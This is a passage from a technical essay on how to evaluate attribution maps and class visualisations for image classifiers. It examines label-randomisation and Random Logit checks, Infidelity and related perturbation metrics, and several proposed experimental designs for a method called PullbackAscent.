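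Guided backpropagation did slightly better here than in the weight test, but its maps for the network trained on shuffled labels still looked plausible. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could also mistake the Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients maps for legitimate ones. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* says of the same experiment that, for most of the methods, the two networks' maps of a handwritten zero look very similar.

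Later studies also used small images for the label test. *GAM* (2021), which proposes an attribution method based on gradients and activations, reports that the method passed both the weight and label tests. Its weight test used a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, but its label test used LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on MNIST. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also used MNIST for its label test of Integrated Gradients, with and without SmoothGrad. Randomising weights requires no training, while shuffling labels requires a new training run, which probably explains the choice of MNIST. We can therefore learn little from these label tests about photographs with cluttered backgrounds.

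### When one object fills the image

An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a network trained to memorise shuffled labels must use the digit, as does a network trained on the true labels. An attribution map that highlights the digit is therefore correct for both networks, and their maps may look alike even if the attribution method works perfectly.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, raised this objection against the weight test. They set shuffled labels aside, but the argument carries over. They describe the problem as confounding: the task determines both what the trained network learns and which images the experimenter uses to test it. To remove the confounding, they compare networks over several tasks in which the same image could occur:

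effect(x) = Σ_t [S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′)] · Pr(t | x)

S is the map, M_t is a network trained on task t, M′ is a network with random weights, and Pr(t | x) is the probability of task t given the image x. Adebayo and colleagues in effect used only the ordinary task for each dataset. Yona and Greenfeld added artificial tasks for which they knew the right answer.

- They deleted the bottom half of each digit with probability ½ and trained a network to tell whole digits from halved ones. On whole digits, its guided backpropagation maps differed clearly from those of a random network.
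- They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the addition and another to name the digit, each with 99% accuracy. The maps highlighted whichever object the network needed.
- They paired small ImageNet photographs, for instance an espresso with a baboon, and labelled each pair by the object from one fixed group of five classes. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet18 to about 77% accuracy on the pairs. Its maps highlighted only the espresso, while those of a random network and of the original pretrained one covered both halves.

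Plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed equally well in these tasks. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that some of the earlier failures may be artefacts of the tasks, and that the check may be too weak to tell methods apart. Their evidence is mainly example maps, but the control in the third task is convincing, because the pretrained network had already learned about photographs and its maps still highlighted both objects. Guided backpropagation still can't distinguish a trained network from a random one on ordinary digits, so these results don't make it useful there.

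The objection matters less when a photograph is accentuated towards a class it doesn't contain. A dominant golf ball may attract changes whatever labels the network was trained on, but that doesn't explain why a run towards "church" would put a steeple there. The objection applies in full when the target is the photograph's own class, because strengthening the golf ball could raise the target's score both in a network that recognises golf balls and in one that has memorised photographs of them.

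### A label test for short ascent runs

Neither the February 2026 nor the November 2026 version of the pullback paper reports a label randomisation test. A small one is feasible on Imagenette, the ten-class subset of ImageNet that Satkiewicz and colleagues used for their February measurements. The design below adapts the published test based on reasoning alone, and nobody has validated it.

The test uses ten ResNet50 networks trained from random starts, five on the true labels and five on different shuffles of them. Each true-label network is paired with a shuffled-label network that starts with the same random weights and is trained on the photographs in the same order. A pretrained ImageNet network is unsuitable as the starting point because it has already learned features of churches and may keep them while it memorises the new labels.

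The two groups should use the same training recipe, and the shuffled networks must fit at least 95% of their labels. Heavy random cropping can prevent this by making photographs harder to memorise, so the recipe may need less cropping than usual, which lowers the true-label networks' accuracy somewhat. Memorising may also change the spread of the ReLUs' inputs. The experimenter should measure that spread and repeat the runs with τ adjusted to it, as in the weight test.

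The next step is to choose 100 held-out photographs and give each a target class that it doesn't contain. PullbackAscent and GradientAscent are then run on all ten networks with the same photographs, targets and settings. At the published speed for ResNet50, the 1,000 PullbackAscent runs take about 42 seconds, so training takes up nearly all of the time.

The judges shouldn't know which network or method produced a picture, and the question they are asked also matters. On shuffled networks, asking which of the ten classes the run was aiming for can't test the method, since the score will be near chance whatever the pictures show. Suppose the backward rule produced a perfect church for every target. The judges would answer "church" every time and be right about one time in ten, because the shuffle assigned the class names at random. That chance-level score would hide a complete failure of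 the method. The same applies to networks with fully random weights.

Judges should also be able to answer "none of these". The share of pictures in which they see any class shows how often recognisable shapes appear, and the share in which they name the target shows whether those shapes match it. If judges see a class in 80% of the pictures from networks trained on true labels and in 10% of those from networks trained on shuffled labels, most of the recognisable shapes depend on the link between content and class. If they see a class in 60% of the shuffled-label pictures, most of the shapes don't depend on that link. Judges may also recognise the photograph's own class from its outlines, so those answers should be counted separately.

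As in the weight test, the uncertainty depends more on the number of networks than on the number of photographs. Ignoring the pairing, there are 252 ways to split ten networks into two groups of five. If the labels made no difference, there would be a 1 in 252 chance that all five true-label networks scored higher than all five shuffled-label networks.

Yona and Greenfeld's remedy suggests another test. Each image places two photographs side by side, one from each of two groups of five classes. One network is trained to classify the object from the first group, and another the object from the second. Both networks learn sensible features from identical images, but for different objects. If runs on the two networks strengthen the same object, the image determines where the changes go. A network trained on ten classes can differ a great deal from the ImageNet networks in the pullback paper,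 so any of these results would apply more to the method in general than to the published pictures.

### Changing only the target class

Random Logit needs no extra training. For each photograph x, it compares the map e for the true class y with the map for another class y′ drawn at random, on the same network:

RandomLogit(x) = correlation( e(x; y), e(x; y′) )

A score of 1 means the two maps are the same apart from brightness and contrast, 0 means they have no linear relation, and −1 means one is the negative of the other. Satkiewicz and colleagues credit the metric to Sixt, Granz and Landgraf. The Quantus library normally compares the maps by structural similarity, but Satkiewicz and colleagues used Pearson correlation instead because they interpret pullbacks as directions.

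These are the average scores from February 2026, on 1,000 Imagenette photographs for ResNet50 and PVT and 500 for VGG11.

| Method | ResNet50 | VGG11 | PVT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution (the deconvnet rule) | 1.000 | 0.998 | −0.002 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.415 | 0.428 | – |
| Absolute value of the gradient | 0.412 | 0.411 | 0.560 |
| PullbackAscent | 0.163 | 0.106 | 0.135 |
| Gradient | −0.038 | −0.043 | −0.002 |
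| Single soft pullback | −0.075 | −0.053 | 0.011 |

Deconvolution clearly fails on the two convolutional networks, where it produces the same picture for every class. This fits the explanation by Sixt and colleagues that rules which pass back only positive signals lose the class information before it reaches the pixels. On PVT, its score equals the gradient's and its other scores are almost the same, probably because PVT uses GELU and so has no ReLUs for the rule to modify.

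On ResNet50, the gradient scores about 0 and its absolute value scores 0.412, although the two differ only in sign. This may be partly because the gradients for different classes are large in the same places. For example, two maps of independent noise, each three times as strong in the left half of the image as in the right, have a correlation of 0, but their absolute values have a correlation of 0.26. A heat map that ignores signs can look much the same for "ostrich" and "church" even when the gradients are unrelated.

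Satkiewicz and colleagues call Guided Grad-CAM's explanations largely target-invariant, citing its score and its edge-like pictures. The score is a correlation of 0.415, which corresponds to about 17% shared variance, so the pictures are stronger evidence for that description than the score is. Satkiewicz and colleagues also conclude that the low scores of their own methods show target specificity rather than class-agnostic structure. PullbackAscent's pictures clearly depend on the target, but its score of 0.163 is the highest among their methods on that network.

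### What the average hides

In November 2026, on ImageNet photographs with ResNet50, PullbackAscent scored 0.212 and GradientAscent scored 0.002. Lower is supposed to be better, so GradientAscent has the better score. The results for different numbers of steps show why the average is a poor guide. The last column gives the root mean square correlation, calculated here from the published mean and standard deviation.

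| PullbackAscent steps on ResNet50 | Published score | Standard deviation | Root mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.152 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.199 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.212 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.219 | 0.14 | 0.26 |

After one step, the score is almost zero because strong positive correlations on some photographs cancel strong negative ones on others. The typical size of the correlation, ignoring its sign, is 0.43. Over ten steps, the score rises to 0.219, which looks like a loss of specificity, but the typical size of the correlation falls. The same happens on VGG11 and PVT.

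The paper's formula takes the absolute value of each photograph's correlation, but a table caption describes taking it after averaging. The caption is right. Absolute correlations lie between 0 and 1, so with a mean of 0.006 their standard deviation couldn't be above 0.08, and the published one is 0.43. Averaging the absolute correlations, as in the formula, would be more informative.

Runs towards two classes can be closely related even when their correlation is strongly negative. If one brightens exactly the pixels that the other darkens, both produce the same pattern with opposite signs. Suppose that, for a given photograph, the backward pass can only produce mixtures of n unrelated patterns, and each class mixes them with its own random weights. The correlations between classes then average zero, with a root mean square of 1/√n, so a root mean square of 0.43 corresponds to between five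 and six patterns. This is only a rough indication of how varied the pictures are, because real patterns differ in strength and classes don't mix them at random.

By this measure, softer gates make the pictures for different classes less varied on ResNet50. When τ rises from 0.3 to 1, the standard deviation for a single soft pullback rises from 0.26 to 0.45, equivalent to a drop from about fifteen patterns to five. On PVT, it rises from 0.32 to 0.51 when the GELU temperature goes from 0.5 to 2. On VGG11, it stays between 0.31 and 0.35. Softening may be removing noise that made the maps look unrelated, or it may be pushing all classes towards a few coarse patterns. Random Logit can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

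Small differences between the averages also mean little. Apart from clipping, a single soft pullback points in the same direction as one step of PullbackAscent, but their ResNet50 scores in the same table are 0.062 and 0.006.

### Noise and untrained networks score well

Noise makes a method look better than it is in this test, as in the weight test, even if the method's maps contain some class features. If a share q of each map's variance is stable and the rest is independent noise, and the stable parts for two classes correlate at ρ, then the maps correlate at q · ρ. With ρ = 0.5, a method whose maps are 97% stable scores 0.49 and one whose maps are 20% stable scores 0.10, although both are equally specific.

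Those two shares match the similarities estimated earlier for PullbackAscent and GradientAscent on ResNet50 under slight changes to the photograph. Dividing each method's Random Logit score by its similarity gives 0.22 and 0.01, so noise alone doesn't explain the gap. But the low score for GradientAscent isn't evidence that its pictures contain class features.

PullbackAscent's picture has a similarity of about 0.97 to the original when the photograph changes slightly and the target stays the same, but 0.21 when only the target changes. This is good evidence that the target has a large effect on the picture. GradientAscent's corresponding drop, from 0.20 to 0.002, is much less informative.

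An untrained network can also pass Random Logit, because with random final weights the positive and negative correlations between two classes cancel on average. The test therefore measures whether the picture changes with the target class, not whether the ostrich picture contains anything related to ostriches.

### Which part of the picture belongs to the target

PullbackAscent's higher score could come from visual features that classes share, as Satkiewicz and colleagues suggest, or from the term common to all class scores, discussed earlier. Shared features would also fit the rise over the first few steps, if the ascent first strengthens features already in the photograph and then adds parts common to many classes, such as eyes or fur. But the score would also rise if the backward rule produced the same texture for every target.

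Choosing the pairs of classes deliberately can separate these explanations. If shared features are responsible, "ostrich" should correlate more with other birds than with "church" or "garbage truck". A texture from the backward rule, or a term common to all classes, should raise the correlation of every pair by about the same amount. Random Logit mixes all the pairs together, and it always includes the photograph's true class, whose features are already in the image. For accentuations, comparing two target classes that are both absent from the photograph would be cleaner.

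A second approach is to run one photograph towards ten targets, average the ten displacements, and subtract the average from each. The remainder is specific to the target. If all ten displacements have the same length and every pair correlates at r, the average accounts for (1 + 9r)/10 of their total squared length, which is 10% when r = 0 and 29% when r = 0.212. Even at 29%, most of each displacement would be specific to its target, but all ten pictures might still share an eye-catching feature.

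In the February paper, Satkiewicz and colleagues describe a ResNet50 run in which a boy's nose turns into a church steeple. They suggest that the method strengthens weak features of the target that were already in the photograph. They also note that all their networks highlight similar features in similar places, which they take as a hint that the features are general. But the networks all started from the same photograph, and any of them could pick up the vertical edge of the nose. If the nose becomes sharper under all ten targets, that sharpening is part of the average across targets, and only what the "church" run adds to it could count as a steeple.

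## Testing whether the picture predicts the network's behaviour

A picture can depend on the trained weights and the target class and still misrepresent how the network responds when an image changes. Perturbation tests check for this. The experimenter alters an image, uses the picture to predict how much the class score will change, and compares the prediction with the actual change.

### Four measures and a three-patch example

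Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a measure called Infidelity:

Infidelity = average over I of [ e · I − (s(x) − s(x − I)) ]²

Here e is the map, s is the class score, and I is what the perturbation removes from the image x. The product e · I is the predicted fall in the score, and s(x) − s(x − I) is the actual fall. Lower values of the measure are better.

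Suppose an image has three patches, showing a neck, a beak and some sky, and each patch has the value 1. The ostrich score falls by 6 when the neck is set to zero, by 3 for the beak and by 0 for the sky. A map with the weights 4, 3 and 1 predicts falls of 4, 3 and 1. Its errors are −2, 0 and 1, so its Infidelity, the mean squared error, is (4 + 0 + 1)/3 ≈ 1.7.

Faithfulness Correlation measures only whether the map's weights and the falls in the score go up and down together. The experimenter replaces random sets of pixels and computes

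FaithCorr = correlation over sets S of [ sum of e in S, s(x) − s(x with S replaced) ]

With one patch per set, the example scores 0.98, where 1 is the best score. However, the sum of the weights does not account for how much each pixel changed. On a scale from −1 (black) to 1, replacing a black pixel with 0 brightens it by 1. If its weight is 2, the map implies that the network's score will rise by 2, but Faithfulness Correlation treats the same weight as a predicted fall. This flaw affects both gradients and pullbacks, because both are directions of change.

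Max Sensitivity measures stability. It is the largest relative change in the map when the image changes slightly:

MaxSens = max over small δ of ‖e(x + δ) − e(x)‖ / ‖e(x)‖

If slight noise changes a map's weights from 4, 3, 1 to 4, 2, 1, the change has length 1 and the original map has length √26 ≈ 5.1, so the sensitivity is 1/5.1 ≈ 0.20. A low sensitivity doesn't mean that the map is right. Yeh and colleagues point out that a map that is the same for every image has a sensitivity of zero, the best possible score.

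Focus tests whether an attribution map puts its positive weight on the parts of an image that show the target class. The experimenter makes a mosaic from photographs of the target class and other classes, then divides the positive weight on the target's photographs by the total positive weight. Usually two of the four photographs show the target, so a map that ignores the class scores about 0.5.

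### The scores for pullbacks

In November 2026, Satkiewicz and colleagues reported these measures for 1,000 ImageNet photographs. In each cell, PullbackAscent comes first and GradientAscent second. The GradientAscent values for VGG11 and PVT are calculated here from the published differences.

| Network | Infidelity (lower is better) | Focus (higher is better) | Max Sensitivity (lower is better) | Faithfulness Correlation (higher is better) |
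|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 5.4 / 29.5 | 0.726 / 0.584 | 0.244 / 1.267 | 0.38 / 0.28 |
| VGG11 | 5.6 / 18.5 | 0.623 / 0.556 | 0.390 / 1.22 | 0.57 / 0.51 |
| PVT | 1.6 / 4.5 | 0.554 / 0.550 | 0.855 / 1.24 | 0.12 / 0.12 |

The advantage is large on the two convolutional networks. On PVT, the gain in Focus is only 0.004, and both methods score close to a map that ignores the class.

Satkiewicz and colleagues made the same comparison for three other pairs of methods: a single backward pass, an average over noisy images and an average over networks with noisy weights. Four pairs, three networks and five measures make 60 comparisons. Pullbacks did better in 46 and worse in 7, and the other 7 were inconclusive because the 95% interval for the difference included zero.

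Pullbacks improved Infidelity and Focus in all 12 comparisons each, and Max Sensitivity in 11 of 12, but they improved the two correlation measures in only 11 of 24. Of those 11 improvements, 10 came from the single pass and the ascent. When pullbacks and gradients were both averaged over noise, pullbacks did better in only 1 of 12 correlation comparisons. Any form of averaging may therefore give some of the advantage that pullbacks have over a plain gradient.

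Five of the seven losses are on Monotonicity Correlation, which is a poor measure for maps with signs. It computes the rank correlation between the pixels' signed weights and the *squared* change in the score from disturbing them. Suppose a linear classifier has the weights −3, 0 and 3. Disturbing each pixel equally gives squared changes in the ratio 9 : 0 : 9, and their rank correlation with the weights is zero, although the map is exactly right. Wins and losses on this measure are therefore weak evidence for or against pullbacks.

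The intervals also cover only variation among photographs. Satkiewicz and colleagues tested one trained copy of each architecture, so the results could differ for a copy trained from another random start. They did not adjust the intervals for the number of comparisons, but if there were no real differences, about three of the 60 comparisons would show one by chance, too few to explain the 46 observed.

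Repeating the step improves Infidelity even without pullbacks. On ResNet50, the published figures imply an Infidelity of 83.3 for a single gradient, against 29.5 for GradientAscent. With pullbacks, repetition lowers the score only slightly on ResNet50, from 6.0 to 5.4, but much more on VGG11, from 16.3 to 5.6, and on PVT, from 6.3 to 1.6.

### From worst to best by rescaling

In the February 2026 version of the paper, PullbackAscent had an Infidelity of about 366,000 on ResNet50, compared with 65 for a single soft pullback and 598 for the gradient. In the November version, it had the lowest Infidelity of all the methods tested on that network. Between the two versions, Satkiewicz and colleagues switched from Imagenette to ImageNet photographs and changed other settings, but the most important change was probably that they began rescaling each map optimally before scoring it.

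Rescaling multiplies the map by the number β that makes its Infidelity as small as possible:

β = average of [ (e · I) · Δ ] / average of [ (e · I)² ]

where Δ is the actual fall in the score. The three-patch example shows the effect.

| Weights for neck, beak and sky | Infidelity | Infidelity after rescaling | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 1 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.98 |
| 400, 300, 100 | 84,482 | 1.0 | 0.98 |
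| −4, −3, −1 | 45.7 | 1.0 | −0.98 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 10 | 6 | Undefined |
| 0, 0, 0 | 15 | 15 | Undefined |

The second map has the same pattern as the first but is 100 times as large, so its Infidelity is very large without rescaling. PullbackAscent had this problem in February. The length of its displacement depends on the step length the experimenter chose and is unrelated to the units of the class score. Its Infidelity of 366,000 means its predictions of the score change were typically wrong by about 600.

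One of the November ablations supports this explanation. A single step of PullbackAscent has the same direction as a single soft pullback but a different length, and after rescaling the two score 5.96 and 5.99. Rescaling is reasonable for comparing patterns, and the February figure is almost no evidence of whether the pattern was right.

But rescaling hides some failures. The third map in the table gets the direction of every change wrong, yet a negative β corrects it. Unless β has to be positive, a run that drew the opposite of what the network responds to could score perfectly. PullbackAscent's Faithfulness Correlation is positive on average on all three networks, which is some reassurance. Rescaling also removes any information about the size of the effect on the score, so the rescaled score doesn't predict what will happen when someone adds the accentuation to a photograph at its actual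 size.

The fourth map gives every patch the same weight, so it can't distinguish a neck from sky. Rescaling still lets it predict the average fall, which cuts its Infidelity from 10 to 6, compared with 15 for a map of zeros. This may matter for the published scores. An optimally rescaled map can't do worse than a map of zeros, because β could be zero. If each map had its own β, the gradient's score of 83.3 means that the average squared score change on ResNet50 was at least 83.3. PullbackAscent's 5.4 would then leave at most 6.5% of it unpredicted, yet its Faithfulness Correlation of 0.38 corresponds to only about 15% shared variance. The two measures may disagree because they use different perturbations. They would also disagree if most perturbations lowered the score by similar amounts, since a map could then predict the typical fall without distinguishing between perturbations.

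An experimenter can check for all of this with little extra work by reporting the sign and size of β, fitting β on half of the perturbations and scoring the map on the other half, and including a flat map as a baseline.

### The perturbation decides which map wins

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) treats the distribution of perturbations as part of the definition of Infidelity. For any distribution, one can calculate the best map. Yeh and colleagues prove that if the perturbations are tiny changes to single pixels, the best map is the ordinary gradient. If each perturbation instead deletes one pixel, the best map multiplied by the image gives the drop in score from each deletion. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the general solution as a least-squares fit and says that the real tension is between fidelity at the image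 and average fidelity over its neighbourhood.

In the two-unit network from the section on backward passes, whether the gradient or the soft pullback predicts the score better depends on the size of the change. The score is ReLU(neck) + ReLU(beak), and on the image (2, −0.3) the gradient is (1, 0) and the soft pullback is (1.00, 0.31). If the beak input changes by 0.1 in either direction, the score stays the same. The gradient predicts this exactly, while the soft pullback wrongly predicts a small change. If the beak input rises by 1, the score rises by 0.7, and if it falls by 1, the score stays the same. Over these two larger changes, the gradient's mean squared error is 0.245 and the soft pullback's is 0.124. The beak weight that minimises this error is 0.35, close to the soft pullback's 0.31.

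The pullback's low Infidelity is evidence that it predicts the effect of large changes better than the gradient does, but not that it describes the network better at the photograph itself, where no direction can be more accurate than the gradient. Giving up accuracy at the photograph for better predictions of large changes is sensible for an accentuation, because the run makes large changes.

The kind of change made to the image matters as well as its size. In the February version, Satkiewicz and colleagues replaced square patches with uniform random values. A map that predicts the effect of covering a neck with random values may not predict the effect of drawing a neck on a church.

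Low Infidelity doesn't guarantee that a map reflects the class decision either. On ImageNet, Yeh and colleagues measured an Infidelity of 0.25 for the gradient and 0.15 for guided backpropagation, with both maps multiplied by the image. Guided backpropagation scored better even though it failed the weight randomisation test and the gradient passed.

Yeh and colleagues say that maps multiplied by the image should be compared separately from maps that are not. The February tables put gradients and pullbacks beside Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input, which include that multiplication, and use one Infidelity formula for all of them. Comparing pullbacks with the plain gradient is therefore safer than comparing them with those two methods.

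Yeh and colleagues also report a small trial that supports their measure. They trained one classifier to rely on a picture of a bird or frog and another to rely on its caption, then asked 16 people to tell from a map whether a classifier used the picture or the caption. Participants answered correctly 88% of the time with the map that had the lowest Infidelity, and 47% to 53% of the time with three others. But the researchers had computed that map to predict the effect of removing exactly the half with the picture or the half with the caption, so the trial favoured it.

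### Settings that trade one score for another

In the ablations by Satkiewicz and colleagues, changing a setting of the method often doesn't move all the scores in the same direction, which suggests that faithfulness is not a single quantity.

| Change to PullbackAscent | Infidelity | Focus | Max Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11, max-pooling temperature from 0.3 to 0.01 | 5.6 → 4.1 | 0.62 → 0.58 | 0.39 → 0.77 |
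| VGG11, max-pooling temperature from 0.3 to 0.5 | 5.6 → 7.3 | 0.62 → 0.63 | 0.39 → 0.35 |
| ResNet50, from 1 step to 10 | 6.0 → 5.5 | 0.75 → 0.67 | 0.12 → 0.36 |
| PVT, from 1 step to 10 | 6.2 → 1.6 | 0.62 → 0.54 | 1.11 → 0.80 |
| PVT, GELU temperature from 1 to 2 | 1.6 → 3.1 | 0.55 → 0.53 | 0.86 → 0.89 |

The first two rows fit poorly with the argument that softening brings the picture closer to the network's behaviour, because Infidelity improves at a temperature of 0.01, where the pooling rule is almost the ordinary one. On VGG11, softening the pooling mainly makes the map more stable and better placed. For the ReLU gates on ResNet50, by contrast, lowering the temperature from 0.6 to 0.3 raises PullbackAscent's Infidelity from 5.4 to 8.4 and more than doubles its Max Sensitivity. Raising the temperature to 1 makes the map slightly more stable but reduces Faithfulness Correlation from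 0.38 to 0.33.

Going from five steps to ten lowers Focus on all three networks, so an experimenter shouldn't quote five-step scores in support of ten-step pictures.

### Retraining instead of perturbing

Covering a patch of a photograph with static produces an image unlike anything in the training set. If the score then falls sharply, the static itself may have disrupted the network, whether or not the hidden patch mattered. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) avoids this problem by training new networks on the masked images.

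They rank the pixels of every image by the size of the gradient. They make one dataset that keeps only the top k% of the pixels and another that keeps only the bottom k%, with all other pixels set to zero. A new network then learns each dataset, and the result is

DiffROAR(k) = test accuracy with the top k% − test accuracy with the bottom k%

A positive value means that pixels with large gradients carry more information about the class than pixels with small ones. Random rankings average zero.

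On CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, ordinary ResNets had negative values when k was below 40%, meaning the pixels with the largest gradients were less useful for recognising the class than those with the smallest. Adversarially trained ResNets had clearly positive values, which grew with the strength of the training. Results were better for simple fully connected networks than for ordinary ResNets. Their gradients ranked pixels well on house numbers (SVHN), but on Fashion MNIST they were no better than a random ranking for most values of k.

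Shah and colleagues then built a dataset in which they knew which part of each image mattered. Each image has two blocks, one above the other in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a meaningless square pattern. The networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the square hardly ever changed their answers. Yet the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks, while those of robust networks highlighted only the digit. When the digit was always at the top, the gradients of ordinary networks also highlighted only the digit.

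They call this feature leakage, because the gradient marks places where a useful feature appears in *other* images. They also prove it can happen in a very wide network with one hidden layer. In a matching experiment, each image consists of ten numbers. One of the first five is +1 or −1 and gives the class, and the rest are zero. An ordinary network classified every image correctly, but its gradient gave equal weight to all five possible positions on every image.

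Leakage suggests that some of the clutter in an ordinary gradient is neither random noise nor evidence about the current image. It also raises a problem for soft pullbacks, which deliberately restore features whose gates are shut on that image. This is useful for an accentuation, since adding a neck to an empty part of the picture would raise the ostrich score, but it makes an attribution map misleading, because a viewer would conclude that the network had detected a neck there.

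DiffROAR is limited because it uses only the size of each pixel's weight and ignores the sign. It also measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, which may not be what the original network used. Suppose an ostrich's neck and beak each identify the bird, and the original network uses only the neck. A new network trained on images without necks will learn the beak and do just as well. The mask can also give the class away, since an ostrich-shaped hole is easy to recognise. Satkiewicz and colleagues report no retraining test, but one could run DiffROAR on their method by ranking pixels by the size of the displacement towards the true class.

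### What some attribution maps cannot reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit that better perturbations can't remove. For reasonably flexible families of models, a map from a complete and linear attribution method can be no better than random guessing for predicting how the model behaves near the input. A method is complete if its weights add up to the difference between the score and a baseline score, and linear if its map for the sum of two models is the sum of their maps. Integrated Gradients is both.

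An example with one pixel shows why. The baseline is 0 and the pixel's value is 1. As the pixel brightens from 0 to 1, one model's score rises steadily from 0 to 1, while another's rises from 0 to 2 at half brightness and then falls back to 1. Completeness forces both maps to give the pixel a weight of 1 − 0 = 1, so nobody could tell from the map whether brightening the pixel a little further would raise the score, as in the first model, or lower it, as in the second.

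Soft pullbacks fall outside these theorems because softening breaks completeness, but that doesn't guarantee that they succeed where complete methods fail. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the exact question and answering it by running the model on many suitable inputs. For an accentuation, the question could be whether a drawn neck raises the ostrich score, which can be checked with one forward pass.

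### When synthetic images take another route

A forward pass on an altered image reveals what the network does with that image, but the network may handle real photographs differently. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Trust Your Eyes*, built networks that exploit this gap. A simplified version of their construction is

s(x) = (1 − g(x)) · s_photo(x) + g(x) · s_fake(x)

where g is close to 0 for photographs and close to 1 for synthetic images. On photographs, the unit behaves normally. An ascent run from noise climbs s_fake and draws whatever its designer chose. The picture is then unrelated to the unit's behaviour on natural images, even though it really does raise the score.

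They also found that an unmodified network processes visualisations very differently from photographs. They proved that visualisation by optimisation is reliable only for a very small set of functions, which doesn't include neural networks in general.

Bareeva and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, achieved a similar deception without adding a circuit. They fine-tuned existing networks to change the gradient in the regions away from natural images that an ascent run passes through, so that it leads to a picture of their choice. The networks kept most of their performance. Someone who audits a network only by looking at such visualisations could mistake a fabricated picture for a faithful one.

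Short runs from real photographs avoid part of this problem. PullbackAscent computes its first direction on an unaltered photograph, where g is close to 0 and the normal branch is active. That step changes pixels by about 7 grey levels, so later directions are computed on altered images. If the run crosses into the region where g is close to 1, it starts drawing the fake. On ResNet50, one step gives nearly the same Infidelity as five, so most of the measured effect doesn't depend on the later images. The later images matter more on PVT, where Infidelity falls from 6.2 after one step to 1.6 after five.

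A developer could still manipulate a visualisation that starts from a photograph by exploiting the kind of constant pixel discussed under robust training. That pixel's weight affects the gradient but not how the network distinguishes photographs.

Another weakness of soft pullbacks is that they depend on how each unit is scaled. A developer could rescale individual units to remove or emphasise parts of a pullback picture without changing the classifier's outputs. A test that only compares scores on photographs would not detect this.

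For ordinary networks that nobody has tampered with, the useful check is the comparison of internal processing. Hamblin and colleagues made one for Feature Accentuation, but only for photographs pushed towards their own class. For a church pushed towards "ostrich", the experimenter would record each layer's responses to the altered church and to real ostriches, and compute

(similarity of altered church to ostriches − similarity of original church to ostriches) / (similarity among ostriches − similarity of original church to ostriches)

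A value near 0 in the middle layers and near 1 at the output would mean that the run had produced an image with a high ostrich score but middle-layer activations unlike those from photos of real ostriches.

### A test with changes of equal size

If the neck in an accentuation is a feature the network uses, it should also raise the ostrich score on photographs that were not used to make it. If the network learned that feature from the data, the neck should also raise the score in other networks trained on the same data. Larger changes tend to have larger effects, so the patterns being compared need the same length. The following design is a proposal that nobody has validated.

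Let d be the displacement from one run, z a held-out photograph without the target class, and m(z) the target's score minus the average score of all classes. The gain at length L is

gain = m(z + L · d/‖d‖) − m(z)

Subtracting the average score removes any term common to all classes. Networks differ in the spread of their scores, so the experimenter divides the gain by the standard deviation of m over ordinary photographs. Suitable lengths for the change are 10, 25 and 50 on the scale from −1 to 1, or roughly 3, 8 and 16 grey levels. Clipping can shorten the change, so the experimenter should choose photographs with few pixels near black or white and check the length after clipping.

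The same source photographs supply four patterns:

| Pattern | What it controls for |
|---|---|
| PullbackAscent towards the target | Nothing: this is the pattern under test |
| GradientAscent towards the target | Patterns that raise the score without showing anything recognisable |
| PullbackAscent towards another class | Texture that the method draws for every class |
| The first pattern with its wave phases scrambled | Smoothness and contrast without the arrangement |

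This test can reuse the three ResNet50 networks from the weight randomisation test, which are the network under test and two others trained from different random starts. Each network classifies 12,000 altered images, from 200 source photographs, five held-out photographs for each, three lengths and four patterns. This requires no new training and little computing time.

The comparison with the scrambled pattern on the original network matters most for faithfulness. If the drawn neck raises the ostrich score no more than its scrambled copy does, the network isn't responding to the arrangement that people recognise. GradientAscent may well produce a larger gain than PullbackAscent on that network because it follows the score's own slope, so a larger gain wouldn't be evidence against the pullback picture.

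The other two networks help show where the pattern came from. Suppose PullbackAscent gains 2.0 standard deviations on the original network and 1.5 on the others, while GradientAscent gains 3.0 and 0.3. Most of the pullback's effect would then be shared across networks, while most of the gradient's would be specific to the original network. Shared effects aren't always meaningful to people, since adversarial perturbations often fool several networks too. A pattern that works only on the original network could also still faithfully show a quirk that only that network has learned.

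## Testing with human judges and planted features

Only people can test whether a class visualisation is human-aligned. Satkiewicz and colleagues call the changes made by PullbackAscent "perceptually aligned" because of how their own figures look, and they count the visual comparisons as important evidence. They report no study with independent judges. Readers can't easily judge the figures themselves, because the captions often name the target class.

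Experimenters can test whether a visualisation is faithful by training a network on a cue they have chosen and checking whether the visualisation reveals that cue. A study with judges doesn't test faithfulness.

### A blinded forced-choice study

In a suitable study, each judge sees a difference image without its label and picks the target from ten class names. Asking "Do you see an ostrich?" would be a weaker test, because the answer depends partly on how readily a judge says yes. If the experimenter assigns the ten targets at random and equally often, judges who see nothing in the images will be right one time in ten on average, even if they always pick the same name.

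The photographs should come from outside the ten classes, because their outlines can otherwise change the score expected by chance. Suppose every photograph shows one of the ten classes and the target is always a different class. A judge who names the class of the outline whenever it is visible will be wrong each time. If outlines are visible in half of 200 pictures and the judge guesses at random on the rest, the expected score is 10 correct instead of 20. A judge who realises that the target never matches the photograph can exclude the outline's class, which raises the chance of a correct guess from one in ten to one in nine.

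The same photographs and targets should supply four sets of pictures:

| Pictures | What they test |
|---|---|
| PullbackAscent on the trained network | Whether people recognise the target |
| GradientAscent on the trained network | Whether ordinary gradients do as well |
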